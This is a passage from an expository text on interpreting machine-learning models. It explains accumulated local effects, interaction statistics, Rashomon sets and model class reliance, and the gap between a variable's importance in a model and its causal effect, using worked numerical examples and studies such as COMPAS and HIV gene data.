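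Averaging the predictions only over cases that really have the value in question would mix the effects of other variables into the curve. In the spending model, each year of age adds 4 to predicted spending. If age and income have a correlation of 0.5 in the town where their standard deviations are 15 and 800, average income rises by about 27 with each year of age, which adds another 5.3. The curve for age would then rise by 9.3 a year, more than twice the true effect.

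Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

1. Divide the variable's range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, set the variable to the upper end and then to the lower end, keep the other variables as they are, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
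3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the curve so that its average over all cases is zero.

In the spending model, moving a person from the lower to the upper end of a ten-year interval adds 40 to their predicted spending whatever their income, because the income term is the same in both predictions and cancels out. The curve therefore correctly rises by 4 a year. The method also moves each case only within its own interval, so it rarely needs predictions for impossible cases.

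In Apley's example with the tree, the ALE curves for both variables were close to the true effects. Apley then added noise to the outcomes and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, whereas many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also takes less computation, since it needs only two predictions per case, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points.

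ALE requires the user to choose the number of intervals. With too few, the curve misses detail, and with too many, each average depends on a handful of cases. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20. Like partial dependence, ALE averages over cases, so it can hide interactions. In the equation from Goldstein and colleagues, the ALE curve for x₂ would also be flat.

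The most serious objection concerns variables that are correlated and also interact. Apley considers a model that predicts x₁x₂, where both variables follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is

ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2

(Apley's text omits the division by two.) If the correlation is positive, this curve is U-shaped. But for any particular case the effect of x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, so no single case's prediction follows a U. The left side of the curve describes cases where x₂ tends to be negative, and the right side describes cases where it tends to be positive. Distant points on an ALE curve therefore shouldn't be compared as if one case could move between them. Apley calls the dispute over which curve is better "largely academic", because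 with an interaction this strong people should look at both variables together.

*GRANITE* (2026) also uses regions to address this problem. Its example compares two kinds of curve for temperature and humidity, one averaged over all cases and the other only over cases with the value in question. The two differed greatly at low and high values, but they nearly agreed within each region after the method divided the data by hour and temperature.

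### Measuring interactions

A partial dependence plot can also show two variables at once, as a surface. Friedman used such plots for a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. Gallium and zirconium were the two most important variables, and the surface showed something a ranking would have missed, that neither had much effect when the other was at its lowest.

Since nobody wants to inspect a surface for every pair of variables, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a score for the strength of an interaction, now known as Friedman's H-statistic. If two variables do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate curves. The H-statistic measures how far this is from true:

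H² = Σ [PD(A, B) − PD(A) − PD(B)]² / Σ PD(A, B)²

The sums run over all cases, and each function is first shifted to have an average of zero. In the two-condition example, this means subtracting 20 from each:

| Case | Joint effect | Sum of the separate curves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds | −20 | −40 | +20 |
| Only A holds | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Only B holds | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Both hold | +60 | +40 | +20 |

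The squared differences add up to 1,600 and the squared joint effects to 4,800, so H² is one third. H² is 1 for parity, where both separate curves are flat, and 0 for the spending model.

Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, offer a related check for a whole model. Their program finds the sum of single-variable curves that best matches the model's predictions and reports the share of the predictions' variance that this sum leaves unexplained. In the two-condition example, the best sum is the least-squares model −20 + 40A + 40B, which leaves 400 of the variance of 1,200 unexplained, or one third, as before.

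H² measures an interaction as a share of the variance in the two variables' joint effect, so it can be large even when the interaction hardly affects the score. Suppose a third condition, independent of the others, adds 200 to the score and holds half the time. The variance of the score rises from 1,200 to 11,200, but H² for A and B is still one third. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing the interaction's variance by that of the whole model in such cases, which gives 3.6%.

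Correlation distorts the score too. If the two conditions occur together as often as in the earlier example, H² falls from one third to one sixth, although the function is the same. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that correlation can also produce large values and that H² sometimes exceeds 1. H² is also slow to compute, because one pair of variables can require up to 2n² predictions, or 200 million for 10,000 cases.

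An accurate model may also contain interactions that do not exist in the world. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a model can use x₁x₂ in place of x₁² and fit almost as well. Noise can create apparent interactions too, so Friedman and Popescu compare H² with the values it takes when the data contain no interactions. They fit a model without interactions, shuffle its residuals among the cases and add them back to its predictions to produce artificial outcomes. They then train the full model on many such datasets and compute H² for each. The H² from the original data is convincing only if it is higher than nearly all of these values.

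### What a curve adds to a ranking

Researchers commonly rank the variables, then draw curves for the top few. For example, *Baseline predictors of response to a group-based speech and communication intervention*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, used permutation importance to choose five variables to plot.

Curves can change how readers interpret a ranking of variables. In a demonstration in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 1,189 patient records with 11 variables to predict heart disease. The type of chest pain ranked among the top variables by Gini importance. The partial dependence plot showed that the forest predicted by far the highest risk for patients with no chest pain symptoms. Someone who saw only the ranking would probably assume that typical heart pain raises the predicted risk.

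Another important variable was oldpeak, which measures how far part of the heart's electrical signal drops during exercise. The average predicted risk rose slowly up to 2 millimetres, rose steeply between 2 and 3 millimetres, and then levelled off at about 0.7. Some individual curves were U-shaped while others only rose, so the averaged curve did not describe every patient. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test the forest on new patients and warn against clinical conclusions, so these curves describe what the forest learned and may include noise.

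Without curves, a surprising ranking can remain unexplained. In *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, a study of 387 women, a score for knowledge about contraception ranked second by Gini importance but was not significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.642). The researchers suspect a nonlinear effect or an interaction but say they cannot confirm it. Individual curves would show whether the forest had learned either. A simpler explanation may be that Gini importance favours variables with many values, such as a knowledge score.

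### When a linear model needs a curve

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues call the coefficients of linear regression the ideal form of an interpretable effect. The partial dependence curve of a variable in such a model is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient, and the individual curves are all parallel to it. A plot would add nothing to the number, but there are three exceptions:

- **Interactions:** If the spending model also included 0.002 × age × income, a year of age would add 6 for someone who earns 1,000 a month and 10 for someone who earns 3,000. The coefficient of 4 would apply only to people with no income.
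- **Transformed variables:** If the model used 200 × ln(income) instead of income, another 100 a month would add 19 to the prediction for someone who earns 1,000 but only 5 for someone who earns 4,000.
- **Link functions:** If the weighted sum is on another scale than the prediction, like the log-odds in logistic regression, the straight line becomes a curve on the scale of the prediction.

*Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (2026), which describes a program for modelling counts with many zeros, uses curves to translate coefficients into predicted outcomes. It calls them partial dependence plots, but a partial dependence plot averages predictions over real cases, whereas these curves hold the other numerical variables at their averages. The two methods agree for a plain linear model but can differ widely when there is a link function. In the earlier logistic example, one more unit of a variable raised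 a risk of 0.10 by 0.26 and a risk of 0.90 by 0.08. The average of those two increases is 0.17, but the same change adds 0.33 for a person halfway between the two in log-odds, whose risk is 0.50.

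## Influence in one model, in other good models and in the world

Suppose a lender trains a random forest to predict defaults, and a chart of permutation importance puts income at the top. People may read three claims into that chart:

1. This forest relies on income.
2. Any model that predicts defaults well would rely on income.
3. Raising people's incomes would change how many of them default.

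The chart supports only the claim about this forest. Räz distinguishes understanding of a model, meaning the function it computes, from understanding with a model, meaning using it to learn about the world. Someone who says that every good model needs income, or that higher incomes would prevent defaults, is trying to understand the world with the forest. Räz argues that this first requires some understanding of the model, because nobody can work out why its predictions fit the world without knowing what it predicts.

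### How a few cases can change a tree

As the example with five points showed, a small change in the data can change the root of a greedy tree and everything below it. This can happen often. Suppose half of 100 patients have an infection, and one test misclassifies 10 of them while another misclassifies 12 others. The algorithm puts the first test at the root. But in about 30% of bootstrap samples from these patients, the second test makes fewer mistakes, and the algorithm would usually choose it instead.

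A forest averages out much of this instability, but it is still one of many possible models. Even when the data stay the same, very different models can predict about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. In the rearrest data that McTavish and colleagues used, small trees that were nearly as good as the best one computed more than 2,000 different functions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same data about which variables matter.

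### The range across all good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose to report the range of a variable's importance across all good models. They first choose a type of model, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set R(ε) contains every model f of that type for which

error(f) ≤ error(reference model) + ε

Model class reliance is the range from a variable's lowest to its highest importance among the good models of a given type. If the highest value is small, none of these models relies much on the variable, and if the lowest value is large, they all do.

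Near-duplicate variables show why the range can be wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.98, and the outcome is their average plus noise with a variance of 100. The best linear model has a mean squared error of 100, and we call a linear model good if its error is at most 110. All of these models qualify:

| Model | Mean squared error | Permutation importance of x₁ | Permutation importance of x₂ |
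|---|---|---|---|
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| x₁ | 101 | 198 | 0 |
| x₂ | 101 | 0 | 198 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 109 | 788 | 194 |

Across all good linear models, x₁ and x₂ each range in importance from about 0 to about 850, so a good model doesn't have to rely on x₁ in particular. But if we shuffle x₁ and x₂ together, keeping each pair of values intact, the error rises by 198 in every row of the table and by at least 135 in any good model. Every good linear model therefore relies on at least one of them.

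The range also depends on the tolerance. If a good model's error may be at most 101, the importance of x₁ ranges only from about 0 to 198.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the score that Rudin criticises. They could not inspect it, so they studied flexible models that predicted its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They express importance as the error after shuffling divided by the error before, so 1 means no reliance:

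| Variables shuffled together | Reference model | Range across good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the error of a good model by at most 56%, and some good models need neither variable. This fits Rudin's suggestion that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, but does not prove it. The conclusion about COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded substitutes for them.

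### Listing every good tree

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that is guaranteed to find the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees, meaning every tree within a chosen limit on error and size. The four methods it was compared with found far fewer of these trees and mostly produced duplicates and trees that were not good enough. Searching for the best tree in each of many random subsamples did not help much either, because many subsamples led to the same tree.

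But the set of good trees can change greatly when the data are resampled. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one dataset of 124 cases. Some samples had only ten good trees and others had more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, which suggests that a tree can be good without relying on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good tree relies on it.

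Their solution, the Rashomon importance distribution (RID), combines the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find all its good trees.
2. Measure the variable's importance in each tree.
3. For every value k, record the share of trees in which the importance is at most k.
4. Repeat this for many samples and average the shares.

The method averages shares, so a sample with ten thousand good trees counts no more than a sample with ten. The result is a distribution that gives a variable's average importance or the probability that its importance is above zero.

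In four simulations, RID and four other methods, including ordinary impurity importance from a random forest, separated all the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. RID was better at estimating how important the variables were. The researchers calculated the importance of each variable in the true function on 500 new datasets, and 95% of the values fell within the intervals that RID had produced from a single dataset. Each of the other methods almost completely missed the true values for at least one variable. When the data contained noise, RID's intervals were also more consistent from one dataset to the next, with a median overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that ignore resampling.

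The researchers then looked for genes that predict whether an HIV-infected cell has a high viral load, using 14,614 cells from two donors. LINC00486, a gene nobody had linked to HIV before, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. Model class reliance alone would not have identified it, because its range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. The researchers call the result strong evidence that good models need this gene. That goes too far, since a probability of 78.4% means that many trees predict well without it. The result is a reason to study the gene in the laboratory, as the researchers propose.

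### Variables that nobody recorded

A list of all good models still covers only models that use the recorded variables. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using data on 10,459 credit applicants. The percentage of a person's credit accounts that carry a balance was clearly important when it was the only variable, but once the models used others too, the range of its importance included zero.

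The UNIVERSE method estimates how important a variable could be if the missing variables were available. If income is missing, for example, the true function among people with the same income depends only on the recorded variables. But this function may predict poorly for people with other incomes, so it may not be in the Rashomon set. UNIVERSE therefore raises the permitted error until the set should include such functions. It then widens the range of importance values further to allow for sampling error and for differences in importance between income groups.

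In tests on four datasets with a hidden variable, the ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. However, the researchers gave the method the correct values for the limit on the error and the difference between groups, both of which users have to guess in practice.

In the credit data, every near-optimal tree relied on the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best tree misclassified 29% of applicants. If the permitted error rises to 32%, the near-optimal trees include one that does not rely on the score. The researchers conclude that other variables "could easily replace" it, but they did not find or test an unrecorded variable that could, so the result shows only that one might.

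### Effects in the world

Even if every good model relies on a variable, changing the variable might not change the outcome. Suppose blood pressure works like this:

- An extra hour of exercise a week lowers blood pressure by 1 point directly and also reduces weight by 1 kilogram.
- Each kilogram of weight raises blood pressure by 0.5 points.
- Each year of age raises blood pressure by 0.5 points directly.
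- Older people exercise less, so people who exercise an hour more are on average four years younger.

An extra hour of exercise therefore lowers blood pressure by 1.5 points, 1 directly and 0.5 through weight. Weight is a mediator, because part of the effect of exercise passes through it. Age is a confounder, because it affects both exercise and blood pressure. The table shows what three models would learn from unlimited data if exercise has a standard deviation of two hours:

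| Variables in the model | Coefficient of exercise | Permutation importance of exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | −3.5 | 98 |
| Exercise and age | −1.5 | 18 |
| Exercise, age and weight | −1.0 | 8 |

All three coefficients correctly describe their models, but only the model with exercise and age gives the full effect of exercise. Without age, the coefficient includes the difference in blood pressure between older and younger people. Adding weight makes the predictions more accurate, but the coefficient then leaves out the part of the effect that passes through weight. Using a random forest does not solve this problem, because a forest that learned the same three functions would have the same importance scores.

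A regression can also give the full effect of one variable and only part of the effect of another. In the model with exercise and age, the coefficient of age is 0.5. But if ageing reduces exercise by 0.0625 hours a year, the full effect of age is 0.5 + 0.0625 × 1.5, or about 0.59. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in such a regression as the full effect of its variable, because medical papers often list these coefficients in their second table.

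### When importance does measure an effect

Fisher and colleagues prove that permutation importance measures causal effects under certain conditions. Their result concerns a treatment that each person either gets or does not get, and a set of background variables recorded beforehand:

- The model gives the true average outcome for every combination of the treatment and the background variables.
- Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it.
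- For every background, some people get the treatment and others do not.

If p is the share of people who get the treatment, its permutation importance is then

p(1 − p) × Σ [(average effect)² + variance of the effect across backgrounds]

where the sum adds the value for treated people to the value for untreated people.

In the two-condition example, suppose A is a treatment assigned by coin toss and B is a background variable. The treatment adds 80 to the score if B holds and nothing otherwise, so its effect has an average of 40 and a variance of 1,600. Each group contributes 40² + 1,600 = 3,200, for a total of 6,400. Multiplying this by ¼ gives 1,600, which is the permutation importance of A calculated earlier.

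Even then, the score does not measure the size of the effect. If only 1% of people got the treatment, its importance would fall to 63, although it would help each of them as much as before. In the parity example, the treatment adds 80 for half of the people and subtracts 80 for the other half, so its average effect is zero, but its importance is 3,200.

Random assignment ensures that the treatment is unrelated to how people would otherwise do. Without it, researchers must use outside knowledge to argue that they have recorded every important confounder. Accurate predictions are not evidence that they have, as the model with weight shows.

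### How far measures agree in practice

Sun, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I*, compared several importance measures on the same forests. They simulated 132 galaxies, each inside a halo of dark matter, and varied four properties: how concentrated the halo is, how fast it spins, how steeply its density rises towards the centre, and what share of its mass is ordinary matter. They then trained forests of 1,000 trees to predict the galaxies' sizes, using 100 different splits into training and test data. The scores in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding:

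| Measure | Concentration | Spin | Inner slope | Ordinary matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Permutation importance, test data | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Permutation importance, out-of-bag cases | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average size of the SHAP contributions | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

All four measures rank concentration first and ordinary matter last, but they differ on the order of spin and inner slope. Sun and colleagues sensibly treat these two as roughly equal when they discuss the forests. They are less careful in their overall conclusions, where they state that concentration comes first "across all diagnostics" and that spin is next. But they also fitted a regression with curved effects and interactions, and one of its two importance measures ranks inner slope first and concentration third. Five of the seven measures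 they used rank inner slope above spin.

A ranking can hide an influence that changes direction, as it does for the share of ordinary matter. Its correlation with galaxy size is only 0.07, partly because more ordinary matter makes galaxies larger when the halo spins fast and smaller when it spins slowly.

The study is unusually well suited to causal questions because the researchers set the four properties themselves, in almost every possible combination. There are therefore no confounders, and the variables are nearly independent. The scores reflect real effects within the simulation, but they depend on the chosen values, such as concentrations of 3, 10 and 20. The researchers also warn that the simulated galaxies are not a representative sample of real ones.

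The type of model can affect a variable's measured influence more than the choice of measure does. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026) report preliminary results on distinguishing gamma rays from cosmic rays in simulated telescope data. They removed one of 15 variables at a time and retrained each model. Removing the width of the image lowered a random forest's quality score by 1.44, from 5.79, but lowered the score of LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, by only 0.13, from 6.73. LightGBM's score fell by 1.02 when they removed a different variable, the distance of the image from the centre of the camera.

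Pagliaro and La Barbera recommend this method over importance scores from a single trained model, but its result depends on which program does the retraining. A physicist who saw only the forest's result might conclude that any accurate model needs the width, but the other model, which is more accurate, hardly needs it.

### Auditing a model in use

An auditor can argue that, for a model already making decisions, a variable's influence in other models and in the world mostly does not matter. If a lender's random forest lowers an applicant's chances because of their sex, the applicant is disadvantaged even if other forests would not do this and sex has no effect on whether people repay. The auditor can test the lender's forest by changing the recorded sex and checking whether the prediction changes, which requires no causal assumptions or alternative models.

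This is a good reply as long as the auditor can run the model. Fisher and colleagues couldn't run COMPAS, so they had to infer its behaviour from a range of other models. An audit also applies only to the version tested. If the lender retrains the forest on next year's data, the new forest may rely more on some correlated variables and less on others.

Other models matter again in deciding what to do about the result. If the forest relies on applicants' postcodes, the lender may argue that it needs them to predict accurately. An equally accurate model that ignores postcodes would refute this, and the low end of model class reliance shows whether one exists among the models considered. Advice to applicants can also raise the causal question. The auditor can change the income figure to check whether a higher income would have changed the forest's decision, but the forest alone can't show whether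 earning more would actually make the applicant more likely to repay.
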